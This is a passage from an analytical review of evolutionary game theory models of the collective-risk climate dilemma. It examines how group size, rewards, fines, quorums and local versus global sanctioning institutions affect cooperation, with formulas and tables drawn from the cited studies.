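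In the 2014 model, each group of six has to avert its own disaster. Wisniewski, Zdyrski and Fu (2025), in *Disrespect Others, Respect the Climate?*, instead gave rich and poor a single environment, a forest that grows better when more people act to protect it. When conditions favoured action, homophily (copying mainly within one's own class) did harm because the rich, who had less to lose, no longer felt pressure from the poor. When conditions were unfavourable, homophily helped because the poor acted alone and kept forest cover at about 45%, rather than following the rich into inaction. Copying across classes is therefore useful only if the more influential class is inclined to act. The model is less informative about free-riding because it directly rewards people for acting when the climate worsens.

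### Many small agreements or one large one

Santos and Pacheco conclude that small-group agreements on regional problems with a high risk and a demanding target may be preferable to world summits. Pacheco and colleagues add that short-term goals are easier to define and that small agreements can grow. Their example is the Western Climate Initiative, which began with a few US states and later took in Canadian and Mexican provinces. Pacheco and Santos see no prospect of success for summits of about 200 countries. They say that earlier studies all used groups of ten or fewer, although their own 2011 paper used groups of up to 48.

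The argument, including the 0.44 for groups of four, holds only if each group that meets its own target is protected, whatever everyone else does. Suppose instead that 48 people face one disaster, which 24 contributions would prevent. Even if they formed twelve groups of four, each with a target of two contributors, a contribution would decide the outcome only if exactly 23 of the other 47 people contributed, and the probability of that never exceeds 0.12.

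Pacheco and Santos let the risk depend on the success of all groups, which only partly links the groups' outcomes. A group that fails faces a lower risk when others succeed, but a group that reaches its own target still loses nothing when the others fail.

When everyone faces one shared disaster, the group is the whole population (N = Z), and the model predicts that imitators will defect at any risk. This result counts against small agreements as much as large ones. It is also weak evidence against summits, because imitators never see the benefit of a contribution that protects everyone equally, while governments can reason about what would happen without their contribution. Governments could therefore still reach the equilibria with exactly M contributors when r exceeds c, even at a summit of 200.

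The case for small agreements is stronger when failure also brings a separate local loss. With c = 0.1 and a threshold of half the group, a local risk above 0.23 could sustain cooperation in groups of four even without the risk of a shared disaster. At the coexistence point for r = 1, about 38 of 48 people would contribute, far more than the 24 needed to prevent the shared disaster too. But if preventing the shared disaster required all twelve groups to meet their targets, the chance of success would be about 70%, no better than for a single group of 48 trying to avert its own disaster.

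These models don't address whether local losses are large enough, which is an empirical question. Vasconcelos notes that the model treats risk as independent of the scale of an agreement. In practice, a smaller group may control less of the danger. Going from groups of 12 to groups of 4 lowers the minimum risk from 0.42 to 0.23, so the smaller groups keep their advantage only if the risk they can avert by themselves falls by less than about half.

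## How large an incentive must be

When the risk is 0.3 and half the members must contribute, groups of 4 can sustain cooperation but groups of 12 cannot. A reward for contributors or a fine for defectors can make cooperation sustainable in the larger groups. Their effect on the choice between contributing and defecting depends on the incentive gap s, the amount by which they raise a contributor's payoff relative to a defector's. A reward of 0.05 creates a gap of 0.05, as does a fine of 0.05 or a reward of 0.03 combined with a fine of 0.02.

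Suppose the gap is the same in every group, however many members contribute. It then simply adds to the advantage of cooperating, which with b = 1 becomes

$$f_C(x) - f_D(x) = r\,\Gamma(x) + s - c.$$

Cooperation grows whenever rΓ(x) + s is greater than c, where r is again the actual risk. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, derived a more general condition. For a rational person to join a collective effort, the reward and the punishment together must exceed the expected cost of joining minus the expected gain from that person's own participation. In the collective-risk dilemma, that expected gain is rΓ(x).

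The condition can also be written as Γ(x) > (c − s)/r, so the incentive acts as a discount on the contribution. Covering half the cost moves the barrier and the coexistence point as far as doubling the risk would.

### Sustaining cooperation and starting it

An institution might want to make stable cooperation possible, or it might want cooperation to grow in a population that has none. These aims can require very different incentives.

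For a coexistence point to exist, the condition has to hold at the peak of Γ, so the gap must satisfy

$$s > c - r\,\Gamma_{\max}.$$

With c = 0.1, r = 0.3 and a threshold of half the group, groups of 4 need no incentive, groups of 12 need a gap of at least about 0.03, and groups of 48 need at least about 0.065. At these minimum gaps, the barrier and the coexistence point coincide, and only about half of the groups would reach the threshold at that point. For 90% of groups of 48 to succeed, the gap must be about 0.085, and cooperation must still start above 40%.

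Starting from nothing is harder. If M is greater than 1, a lone cooperator is never pivotal, so Γ(0) = 0 and the first cooperators do better than defectors only if

$$s > c.$$

Neither the risk nor the size of the group appears in this condition. The incentive has to cover the whole cost of contributing, and contributing then pays in every group, whatever the others do, so the dilemma disappears. (If M = 1, a lone cooperator is always pivotal, and r + s only has to exceed c.)

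Smaller incentives still help a population that already has some cooperators. For groups of six with M = 3, c = 0.1 and r = 0.5:

| Gap s | Barrier | Coexistence point | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 86% |
| 0.025 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 95% |
| 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 98% |
| 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 | over 99% |
| above 0.1 | none | everyone cooperates | 100% |

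In *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern for small incentives in a population of 50. However, they divided a fixed budget among the recipients, so the gap varied with the number of recipients.

High thresholds make the barrier much harder to remove. In groups of 48 that need 24 contributors, at r = 0.3, a gap of 0.099 covers 99% of the cost but still leaves a barrier of 30%. Cooperators are then never more than 0.001 behind defectors, so the pull back towards defection is very weak, and a little exploration could overcome it.

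Pacheco and colleagues conclude that sanctions need not be high when there is a risk of disaster. This holds for a population that already has enough cooperators or can get past the barrier in some other way, but not for a very large population of defectors who only imitate one another.

The two requirements also converge as the group size N approaches the population size Z. For groups of 48 in a population of 50, again with M = 24 and r = 0.3, the minimum gap for a coexistence point rises from 0.065 to 0.094. If a single disaster threatens everybody, N = Z and the minimum gap is c, so imitators will contribute only when the incentive covers the full cost.

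The reward needed to start cooperation depends partly on the payoff formula. Under Fontanari's rule, where everyone hit by the disaster finishes with nothing, a lone cooperator earns c(1 − r) less than a defector on average. If players keep the reward after a disaster, it needs to exceed only that amount, which is 0.05 when c = 0.1 and r = 0.5. The reward must still exceed c if the disaster wipes it out too.

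People also have to notice the incentive. *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) models players who misjudge one another's payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which defecting always yields a higher payoff. Without errors, the incentive must exceed c. The paper's equations imply that if cooperators see only half of what fined defectors lose, a fine must exceed 1.33c to start cooperation. Once cooperators are common, the same error can help, because it also makes free-riding look less profitable.

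### What chance contributes

In a finite population, chance can do part of the work by carrying the population over the barrier. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, derived the smallest constant incentive that keeps the expected frequency of cooperation at or above a chosen level ω. They assume that exploration is so rare that the population is almost always uniform. Their formula uses the average advantage of cooperators across all possible mixed populations. In the collective-risk dilemma this average is easy to find, because the pivotal probability averages exactly 1/N, whatever the threshold. The condition becomes

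$$s \;\ge\; c - \frac{r}{N}\,\frac{Z-N}{Z-1} + \frac{1}{\beta (Z-1)}\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}.$$

For groups of six in a population of 50, with r = 0.5 and β = 5, a gap of 0.025 is enough for cooperation half the time, and 0.034 is enough 90% of the time. Both are well below the 0.1 that a very large population would need for cooperation to start when no one is cooperating. At r = 1, no incentive is needed. But risk contributes less as groups grow. In groups of 12 at r = 0.3, a population of 50 needs a gap of about 0.08 to cooperate half the time, so chance reduces the required gap by only a fifth.

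These figures are probably too high for populations that explore more. Without any incentive, the formula predicts cooperation only 0.2% of the time at r = 0.5, whereas the same population achieves 72% group success when players explore in 1% of revisions. The results differ because small populations need regular exploration to keep cooperation going.

### When an incentive can be withdrawn

A temporary incentive can have a lasting effect because starting cooperation takes a larger incentive than sustaining it. The effect lasts only if the risk is high enough for a coexistence point to exist without the incentive (rΓ_max > c), and if, by the time the incentive ends, the population has passed the barrier that exists in the game without it.

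Cooperation must pass a higher barrier to grow without the incentive than with it. With groups of six, r = 0.5 and s = 0.05, cooperation grows from any level above 12% while the incentive is in place, but the barrier returns to 20% when the incentive ends. If the institution stops paying at 15%, cooperation therefore collapses. If it waits until the share of cooperators is safely above 20%, cooperation continues to 63% by itself. If the share has already reached 74%, it falls back to 63% and stays there.

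At r = 0.25, these groups have no coexistence point without the incentive, so the incentive has to be permanent. The same is true at r = 0.3 for groups of 12 or 48 that need half their members to cooperate. Temporary incentives are thus least useful where populations most need help, which is when the risk is low or the groups are large.

Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games*, describe an incentive that ends on its own. Their population contains cooperators, defectors, and rewarders, who contribute to the public good and also pay into a reward fund. The fund grows by a fixed factor and is split equally among everyone who contributed to the public good. A lone rewarder among defectors gets the whole fund back, and rewarders can spread if their profit from the fund exceeds the cost of contributing to the public good. In the main example,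 a payment of 0.1 into the fund returns 0.25, so the profit is 0.15, which exceeds the contribution cost of 0.1.

Cooperators who take the rewards without paying into the fund then displace the rewarders, and the fund collapses. If the risk is high enough to produce two equilibria, cooperation survives. If it is lower, defectors return and the population can cycle through defection, rewarding and cooperation. The model illustrates both conditions for withdrawal well, but the fund has to earn a return of 150%, and Sasaki and Uchida don't explain where the money comes from.

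Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, studied a rule under which an institution rewards cooperators only while their number is below a set level. They applied it to games without a threshold, where cooperators are at the same disadvantage however many there are, so cooperation cannot sustain itself once payments stop. In a collective-risk dilemma with sufficient risk, an institution could set the level just above the barrier past which cooperation sustains itself, and might rarely need to pay again.

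Outcomes in other games with incentives also depend on history. Hintze (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, found that punishment could stabilise cooperation where it would otherwise fail, but also defection where cooperation would otherwise succeed. Oliver describes a cycle in the enforcement of rules such as compulsory immunisation. Enforcement lapses when nearly everyone complies, because it no longer seems worth its cost. Compliance then falls until enforcement is worthwhile again. In the collective-risk dilemma, one would expect such a cycle mainly where cooperation cannot last without the incentive.

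### The gap per person and the total bill

Two schemes that create the same payoff gap between cooperators and defectors can cost very different amounts. As Oliver points out, an institution using rewards must reward everyone who cooperates, while one using fines must fine everyone who does not. If changing one person's payoff by s costs the institution s, a population of Z with a share x of cooperators costs sxZ per round under rewards and s(1 − x)Z under fines. Rewards are therefore cheaper than fines when less than half the population cooperates, and more expensive when more than half does. Oliver therefore expects rewards where a few contributors are enough, as in lobbying, and punishments where nearly everyone must take part, as in a strike.

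In the example with six members and r = 0.5, a gap of 0.05 requires 0.037 per person per round in rewards at the coexistence point, but only 0.013 in fines. As the gap approaches 0.1, the cost of rewards rises to 0.1 per person. The cost of fines peaks at about 0.015 and then falls to zero because there are fewer defectors to fine.

This comparison leaves out the cost of detecting defectors and maintaining a credible threat, which remains even when nobody defects. It also ignores any revenue from fines. Some rewards don't cost more as more people take part. Oliver's example is entertainment at a rally, which costs the same however many people come.

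Duong and colleagues (2025) calculated the expected total cost of incentives from when one player in a uniform population changes strategy until the population is uniform again. When selection is very strong and the gap favours cooperation at every mixture, the total approaches Z²s for rewards and Z²s/(Z − 1) for fines. With Z = 50 and s = 0.1, rewards cost 250 and fines about 5. The population is then almost always fully cooperative, with an occasional lone defector. Until that defector switches, the institution must either reward 49 people or fine one. The true difference is larger, because the calculation excludes rewards paid while everybody cooperates.

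A larger gap can also reduce the total cost by bringing about cooperation sooner, so the smallest sufficient gap is not always the cheapest. In Duong and colleagues' simulations of the collective-risk dilemma, the total cost first rose with the size of the incentive, then fell, and then rose again when selection was strong.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*, found an exact optimum for a prisoner's dilemma on a network. Under pairwise comparison, the incentive s must exceed c, and the total cost is lowest at s = 2c. Cooperation spreads at a speed proportional to s − c, so the time it takes is proportional to 1/(s − c). Wang and colleagues measure the cost per unit of time by the square of the amount spent, which makes the total cost proportional to s²/(s − c). The optimum of 2c depends on this squaring.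 If the cost were the amount spent, the total would be proportional to s/(s − c), and a larger incentive would always be cheaper, at least while the speed kept rising in proportion to s − c.

They also found that fines cost less than rewards if the initial share of cooperators exceeds the final share of defectors the institution will tolerate. Under their formulas, rewards cost about 18 times as much as fines when cooperation rises from 50% to 99%. Without the squaring, the ratio is about 6.

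The same calculation for the collective-risk dilemma, in a large, well-mixed population, gives an incentive that changes as cooperation spreads. Below the barrier, cooperators are c − rΓ(x) behind, and the cheapest gap is twice that amount:

$$s(x) = 2\,\bigl[c - r\,\Gamma(x)\bigr].$$

With six members and r = 0.5, the required incentive starts at 0.2 when almost nobody cooperates, falls to 0.13 at 10% cooperation and reaches zero at the barrier of 20%. If an institution paid only this amount, however, cooperation would spread more and more slowly as it neared the barrier and never quite reach it. The institution would have to keep paying slightly more than the formula gives until the population was safely past the barrier.

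## Institutions that exist only if enough members pay for them

The calculations above assume an institution that already has the money and authority to give rewards and impose fines. States negotiating over the climate have no such authority above them, so they would have to create one and pay for it themselves. When an institution deters defectors, everyone who contributes to the public good benefits, including those who paid nothing towards the institution. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) therefore describes a sanctioning system as itself a public good. Such a system often has a threshold too, because an inspectorate or a court needs a minimum budget to operate.

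Members can thus free-ride by refusing to contribute to the public good. They can also contribute to it but leave others to pay for enforcement, which is called second-order free-riding.

### A tax, a fine and a quorum

*A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) adds a third type of player, the punisher, to the cooperators and defectors of the collective-risk dilemma. Punishers contribute to the public good and also pay a tax τ to a sanctioning institution. If the number of punishers reaches a quorum, the institution charges every defector a fine φ. Otherwise it fines no one, and the punishers still lose their tax. A global institution counts punishers and fines defectors across the whole population, while a local one does both within a single group.

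With b = 1, the payoffs in a group with j contributors, counting cooperators and punishers together, are

$$\Pi_C = \begin{cases} 1-c & \text{if } j \ge M \\ 1-r-c & \text{if } j < M \end{cases} \qquad \Pi_P = \Pi_C - \tau \qquad \Pi_D = \begin{cases} \Pi_C + c - \varphi & \text{with a quorum} \\ \Pi_C + c & \text{without one.} \end{cases}$$

Here r is again the actual risk. In their main calculations, Vasconcelos and colleagues use a population of 100 and groups of four that need three contributors. Contributing costs 0.1, the tax is 0.03 and the fine is 0.3. The quorum is 25%, so a global institution needs 25 punishers and a local institution in a group of four needs one.

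In a large population with a global institution, the average payoffs differ as follows, where Γ is the chance that exactly two of a player's three partners contribute:

| Difference in average payoff | Too few punishers | Enough punishers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators minus defectors | rΓ − 0.10 | rΓ + 0.20 |
| Punishers minus defectors | rΓ − 0.13 | rΓ + 0.17 |
| Punishers minus cooperators | −0.03 | −0.03 |

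The fine is three times the cost of contributing, so once there are enough punishers, contributing earns more than not contributing at any level of risk. But punishers always earn 0.03 less than cooperators, whether or not there are enough punishers.

Fines are also very cheap to impose in this model. Twenty-five punishers pay a total of 0.75, which lets the institution take 0.3 from each of 75 defectors, or 22.5 in total. A credible threat may indeed cost much less than the harm it threatens, but some sanctions, such as trade restrictions, also hurt those who impose them.

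### How a global institution rises and lapses

Suppose the actual risk is 0.2, just below the 0.23 that groups of four need to sustain cooperation without an incentive. When nearly everyone defects, a punisher earns about 0.13 less than a defector. Random exploration creates punishers and imitation removes them, leaving an average of only one or two in a population of 100. Reaching 25 punishers would take a long series of chance increases.

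If it happens, defectors earn at least 0.17 less than punishers and at least 0.2 less than cooperators. With the selection strength used here (β = 5), a defector who compares payoffs with a punisher switches to punishing with a probability of at least 0.70, and soon almost everyone contributes.

The institution then has hardly anyone left to fine, but punishers still pay for it. A punisher who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.54, and a cooperator who looks at a punisher switches with probability 0.46, so the number of punishers slowly falls. Without exploration, their share would take about 15 revisions per player to fall from half the population to a quarter. Below a quarter, the fines stop, defectors again earn more than cooperators, and cooperation collapses. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that at this risk, defection is widespread most of the time.

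At a higher risk, a global institution can work as a temporary incentive. When the risk r is 0.3, a large population without fines has a coordination barrier at 45% contributors and a coexistence point at 84%. Once the institution had raised the share of contributors above 45%, most people would keep contributing even after it lapsed.

### Why cooperators displace the punishers

If every contributor had to pay the tax, punishers would compete only with defectors, and an institution that had passed its quorum could last. Vasconcelos and colleagues also studied such a population, with local institutions, groups of ten and a quorum of three. It had a lower barrier and fewer defectors at the coexistence point than a population of ordinary cooperators and defectors. Even without any risk of disaster, defectors were in the minority for a significant amount of time, although the fine (0.1) was less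 than the combined cost of contributing (0.1) and paying the tax (0.02).

Second-order free-riders lose when they cause cooperation to collapse. At a risk of 0.2, each member of a population of defectors can expect a payoff of 0.8. If everyone contributes and a quarter also pay the tax, cooperators receive 0.90 and punishers 0.87. If cooperation would otherwise collapse, a far-sighted cooperator who knew that there were exactly 24 other punishers would therefore be better off becoming the twenty-fifth.

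Imitators miss this benefit because they compare what different people earn at the same moment. The fine changes only defectors' payoffs, so punishers' and cooperators' payoffs differ only by the tax. The benefit of enforcement comes later, once other people have changed their behaviour, and both cooperators and punishers receive it. The same is true of local institutions, although they last longer.

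### What random exploration changes

Exploration supplies the first punishers and replaces some of those who stop paying. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the exploration rate between 0 and 5% at a risk of 0.3. When players explored more often, both kinds of institution existed more of the time and more groups reached their threshold.

In a large population where a global institution is already fining defectors, the estimated share of punishers settles at about 6% if players explore in 1% of revisions. That is far below the quorum, so the institution lapses. If players explore in about 5.5% of revisions, the share settles at 25% and the institution can continue indefinitely.

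The way exploration works in the model somewhat favors the institution's survival. A cooperator who explores is equally likely to become a punisher or a defector, so exploration constantly adds people who pay the tax, and the model doesn't explain why they do. If real governments experimented with free-riding more often than with funding enforcement, exploration would help less.

### Making enforcement worth paying for

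An institution can also fine those who don't pay for it. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) describes a model in which cooperators who don't pay are fined no more than defectors, since their offence is less serious. In the game with a tax of 0.03, any such fine above 0.03, a tenth of the fine for defectors, would give punishers a higher payoff than cooperators once the institution was active.

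Collecting the money for punishment in advance makes it possible to identify members who don't pay. If people instead punish defectors individually after the game, nobody can tell who would have punished when everyone has contributed. In an experiment by Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, most participants chose a paid enforcer over punishing others themselves when those who did not punish also faced punishment.

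Fining non-payers stabilises an institution, but it doesn't help the first 24 punishers, who pay before the institution exists to collect fines. Sigmund and colleagues found a similar difficulty in a game without a quorum. Their players could contribute, defect, pay into a punishment fund as well as contributing, or stay out of the joint project for a small safe income. In the limit of strong imitation and rare exploration, punishers made up only a seventh of the population in the long run without fines for non-payers, but nearly all of it with them. If nobody could stay out, defectors took over even when the fund could fine non-payers. This is discouraging for climate policy, because no country can escape the effects of climate change by staying out of an agreement.

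People may also pay for enforcement if others respond to it quickly enough. In *Sanctions as honest signals*, Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014) told players whether an institution existed before they decided whether to contribute. This allowed for opportunists, who pay no tax and contribute only if they would otherwise face a fine. Because one taxpayer was enough to create an institution, a lone taxpayer among opportunists made everyone else in the group contribute and benefited immediately.

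In the main example, with groups of five, the population settled at about 77% opportunists and 23% taxpayers, and all members contributed in about 73% of groups. No one fined the opportunists for not paying. Their share stayed limited because, when taxpayers became rare, more opportunists ended up in groups where nobody contributed. The result depends on members being able to see whether an institution exists and on one taxpayer being enough to create it. If an institution needed two taxpayers, the first one among opportunists would again pay without getting an institution.

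### Protection that also covers defectors

The model by Li and colleagues, in which protective cooperators pay to reduce the risk of disaster for their whole group, also has a quorum. Ordinary and protective cooperators both pay 1 into a common pool, which is multiplied by 2.3 and shared equally among the group's five members. Each contributor gets back 0.46 from their own payment, so contributing has a net cost of 0.54.

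A disaster costs every member 4. Its probability is zero if nobody defects, 75% with one defector and 94% with two. Protective cooperators pay another 0.4 for protection. In the main example, protection works only if at least two members of the group pay for it. It then reduces the probability of disaster for everyone in the group by a fraction ω, the protection's effectiveness.

Protective cooperators differ from ordinary ones in average payoff by

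$$P_S - P_C = 4\,\omega\,\Psi - 0.4.$$

Here Ψ is the chance that exactly one partner is a protective cooperator, with each such group weighted by its probability of disaster. Protective cooperators can thus earn more than ordinary cooperators, while punishers never can in the model of Vasconcelos and colleagues. A player who completes the quorum for protection immediately reduces their own expected loss, whereas a player who completes the quorum for a fine reduces only the payoffs of defectors.

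The first few protective cooperators almost never meet one another, so each earns about 0.93 less than a defector, no matter how effective the protection would be. If they are 1% of the population and everyone else defects, even perfect protection offsets only about 0.15 of this difference.

In a population of only defectors and protective cooperators, the cooperators can still sustain themselves once ω exceeds about 0.53, but only if their share of the population first passes a threshold. Solving the payoff equations puts this threshold at about 12% when ω is 0.7, 8% when it is 0.9, and 7% even when protection is perfect.

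When ω is 0.9, the population can settle into any of three stable states:

- **Everyone defects.** Disaster is almost certain, and one more contributor barely reduces the risk. The average payoff is about −4.0.
- **Everyone is an ordinary cooperator.** A single defector would save 0.54 but raise the probability of disaster from zero to 75%, at an expected cost of about 3. The average payoff is 1.3.
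- **About half defect and half are protective cooperators.** The average payoff is about −0.6.

In the mixed state, protective cooperators complete the quorum often enough to earn as much as defectors. Ordinary cooperators cannot spread there, because giving up defection reduces a person's expected loss by only about 0.06, far less than the 0.54 it costs to contribute. Which state the population reaches depends on its initial mix of strategies.

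Protection therefore allows a population to escape almost certain disaster even if some members still defect, but it can leave the population well short of full cooperation. It makes defecting safer, whereas a fine makes it less attractive. Both institutions become useless once nobody defects, and the people who pay for them then decline relative to ordinary cooperators. That decline does no harm in Li and colleagues' example, where full cooperation is stable without protection, but in the punisher model at low risk it lets defectors return.

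### What the size of the quorum does

A lower quorum makes a global institution that fines defectors easier to start and slower to lapse. Without exploration, punishers would take about 39 revisions per player to fall from half the population to 5%, and about 15 to fall to 25%. Exploration in 1% of revisions keeps about 6% of a large population punishing, so a quorum of 5% could stop the institution from repeatedly forming and lapsing.

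This advice depends on a fine of 0.3 being just as effective with five taxpayers as with 25. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models a repeated game in which punishers lose less payoff in total when more of them join in punishing a defector. Punishers give up some payoff to signal their willingness to punish, and punish only if enough others have signalled too. They do better than non-punishers only in groups with exactly the number of punishers required, because each of them is then necessary for cooperation.

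Raising the quorum in this model increases both the share of punishers needed at the start and the share that remains in the long run. But in groups of 18, when the total benefit of cooperating was twice its cost, punishment could not last if a quorum of fewer than four punishers could trigger it. With so few people sharing the cost, punishing was not worthwhile even when each punisher was needed to reach the quorum.

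For protection, Li and colleagues compared three quorums in groups of five, keeping the other values the same:

| Quorum | Least effectiveness for a stable mixture with defectors | Protective cooperators at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 95% |

With a quorum of two, less effective protection cannot support a mixture. With a quorum of three or four, a mixture can exist at somewhat lower effectiveness, but ordinary cooperators can spread into it because defectors still face enough risk to make contributing worthwhile. More effective protection removes the cooperators' advantage and makes the mixture stable. The higher minimum effectiveness in these cases is therefore not simply a drawback of a larger quorum, because below it the remaining risk still discourages defection.

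## Local against global institutions

In the punisher model, a quorum of 25% means 25 taxpayers for a global institution in a population of 100, but only one for a local institution in a group of four. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared the two kinds of institution on that basis. Group achievement, with r as the actual risk, was:

| Risk r | One global institution | Local institutions |
|---|---|---|
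| 0.2 | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 97.6% |

The costs and the threshold of three in four are as before, and players explore in 1% of revisions. At r = 0.5, most groups reach the threshold even without an institution, so neither local nor global institutions add much. At r = 0.2, whether groups reach the threshold depends almost entirely on which type of institution they have.

Local institutions also existed more of the time than a global one. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured this for local institutions as the long-run fraction of groups with enough punishers, and for a global institution as the fraction of time the whole population had enough.

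### Starting sooner and fading slowly

Consider a large population that contains only punishers, in a share x, and defectors. A punisher pays 0.13 in contribution and tax, while a defector risks a fine of 0.3. If F(x) is the probability that a defector has to pay the fine, the difference in average payoff is

$$f_P - f_D = r\,\Gamma(x) - 0.13 + 0.3\,F(x), \qquad \Gamma(x) = 3x^2(1-x).$$

Under the local rule, a defector is fined if at least one of three partners is a punisher, so the probability of a fine is F(x) = 1 − (1 − x)³, where x is the share of punishers. At x = 0.15 this is 0.386, which makes the average fine 0.116. At r = 0.2, the chance of being pivotal adds 0.011. The total of 0.127 is just short of the 0.13 that punishers need to match defectors, so they overtake defectors at a share of about 15%.

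Under the global rule, F is zero below the 25% quorum and one once punishers reach it. The term rΓ(x) never exceeds 0.089 at this risk, so punishers do worse than defectors below the quorum and better from there on. In a population of 100 that starts with only defectors, the number of punishers therefore has to reach about 15 by chance under the local rule, and 25 under the global rule, before they do better than defectors.

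Local and global institutions differ more once most people contribute. As cooperators slowly displace punishers, a global institution stops fining anyone once the share of punishers drops below 25%. Local fines only become rarer, since some groups still contain a punisher. At a risk of r = 0.2, rare fines are enough to sustain cooperation. Cooperation lasts by itself at a risk of 0.23, so at 0.2 it needs an incentive gap of only 0.011, which punishers supply on average when they are just 1.3% of the population.

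Without exploration, the share of punishers would take about 15 revisions per player to fall from a half to the global quorum, and about 58 to fall to 1.3%. In a large population, exploration keeps the share at 6%. The average local fine is then 0.05, which is enough to keep about 90% of people contributing and about 95% of groups above the threshold. Vasconcelos and colleagues found only 56.6% of groups above the threshold in a population of 100, presumably because chance also returns the population to defection for long periods. If the population had only these two states, it would spend about three-fifths of its time in the cooperative one.

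Local institutions are also very easy to rebuild in this model. Groups form at random, and any group that includes a punisher immediately has a working institution, with no founding costs. A real inspectorate or court would take longer to set up.

A global institution, when it exists, is stronger than local ones. With 25% punishers, it fines every defector, whereas local institutions fine a defector with probability 0.58 because many groups contain no punisher.

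### How much depends on the quorum

A 25% quorum is unusually easy to meet in a group of four, because one person is enough. If the advantage of local institutions came from small scale alone, it should persist in larger groups where 25% means several people.

The table below repeats the calculations for larger groups, again with a threshold of 75% and a large population. The third column gives the share at which punishers overtake defectors at r = 0.2 if there are no ordinary cooperators. The last two columns give the lowest risk at which cooperation can last, first without an institution and then with local institutions supported by 6% of the population.

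| Group size | Quorum | Punishers overtake defectors at | Least risk, no institution | Least risk, local institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 15% | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 2 | 20% | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 3 | 22% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 5 | 23% | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Some of the advantage of local institutions comes from small group size. The composition of small groups varies a lot, so a few of them reach 25% punishers even when the population as a whole is far below that. This effect shrinks quickly as groups grow. Local institutions lower the critical risk by about 0.06 in groups of eight, half as much as in groups of four, and barely lower it in groups of 20.

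Changing only the quorum has a much larger effect. If one punisher were enough in groups of eight, punishers would overtake defectors at 8% instead of 20%, and a population with 6% punishers could sustain cooperation even if there were no risk of disaster. Groups of eight would then do better than groups of four. With a quorum of 10%, the global institution would likewise let punishers overtake defectors sooner, at 10%, which is earlier than under the local rule. With a quorum of 5%, the institution could also last.

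The gap between 0.05% and 56.6% mostly reflects how many people it takes to start an institution. Setting the quorum at the same percentage for local and global institutions gives each the same budget per member, which is reasonable if the cost of enforcement grows in proportion to the number of people covered. But if an institution has large fixed costs, such as a legal staff or a monitoring system, a single global one needs less money per member than 25 local ones, and its quorum should be a smaller percentage.

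Vasconcelos and colleagues note in their supplement that a local institution becomes a global one as group size N approaches Z, so the local advantage should vanish. They also varied the group size while keeping the quorum at 25%, and local institutions still did significantly better over a wide range of sizes, so the advantage doesn't depend entirely on a quorum of one. However, larger groups need a higher risk to sustain cooperation, so the benefit appears at higher risks than in groups of four. Their example with a quorum of three in groups of ten can't be used for this comparison because it has no ordinary cooperators and no global institution.

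Vasconcelos later repeated the comparison with a population of 200, groups of eight that needed six contributors, and a local quorum of two. At r = 0.2, local institutions removed the population's tendency to return to full defection, while the global institution did not. This does not directly answer the objection, because players explored in 5% of revisions instead of 1%. The higher rate keeps roughly 19% of a contributing population punishing, which raises the average local fine above the cost of contributing. At 1%, the average fine in groups of eight would be about 0.019, roughly half of the 0.036 needed at this risk.

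In *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance*, Garrido, Santos and colleagues (2025) made fines depend on what punishers pay. They used groups of eight with a threshold of six and a quorum of two. The institution doubled the taxes it collected and divided the resulting penalty among the group's defectors. If two members pay 0.03 each and the other six defect, each defector loses only 0.02, compared with 0.3 in the 2013 model. Local fines modestly lowered the risk at which group achievement reached 50%, from about 0.755 without institutions to about 0.695. Because Garrido and colleagues changed the quorum and the size of the fine together, the effects of the two changes can't be separated. They also did not include a global institution.

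### Ostrom and polycentric governance

Vasconcelos and colleagues presented their result as support for the political economist Elinor Ostrom's argument that climate policy should be polycentric, with many decision-making centres acting independently at different levels, from cities to international bodies. In *Cooperation Dynamics of Polycentric Climate Governance*, Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2015) likewise concluded that several sanctioning institutions are more efficient than a single global one.

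Ostrom's argument is broader than the comparison in these models. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* builds on her argument and lists six advantages, among them learning from one another's experiments, greater legitimacy, and competition between decision makers. Players in the punisher model learn in a crude way, by copying those who earn more, but nothing in the model corresponds to legitimacy or to competition between institutions. The model also compares many isolated institutions with one global institution, whereas a polycentric system can have both, and its parts can cooperate. Pacheco and colleagues go well beyond the model when they conclude that global institutions such as the UN do not improve the odds of solving climate change.

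One of Ostrom's more specific observations has held up well in the same framework. Many of the successful communities she studied used graduated sanctions, which become more severe as the harm increases. In *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020) let the fine rise with the number of defectors in the group, most steeply around the largest number at which the group could still reach its threshold. They kept the average fine, taken over all possible numbers of defectors, equal to the fixed fine. In one version, the tax rose in the same way.

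With local institutions and a low risk, graduating both the fine and the tax more than tripled group success. Graduating only the fine increased cooperation but left the number of punishers almost unchanged. The graduated tax matters because punishers pay very little when there is hardly anyone to punish, so cooperators no longer have much of an advantage over them. It therefore addresses the main weakness of sanctioning institutions, that they lose supporters when they succeed.

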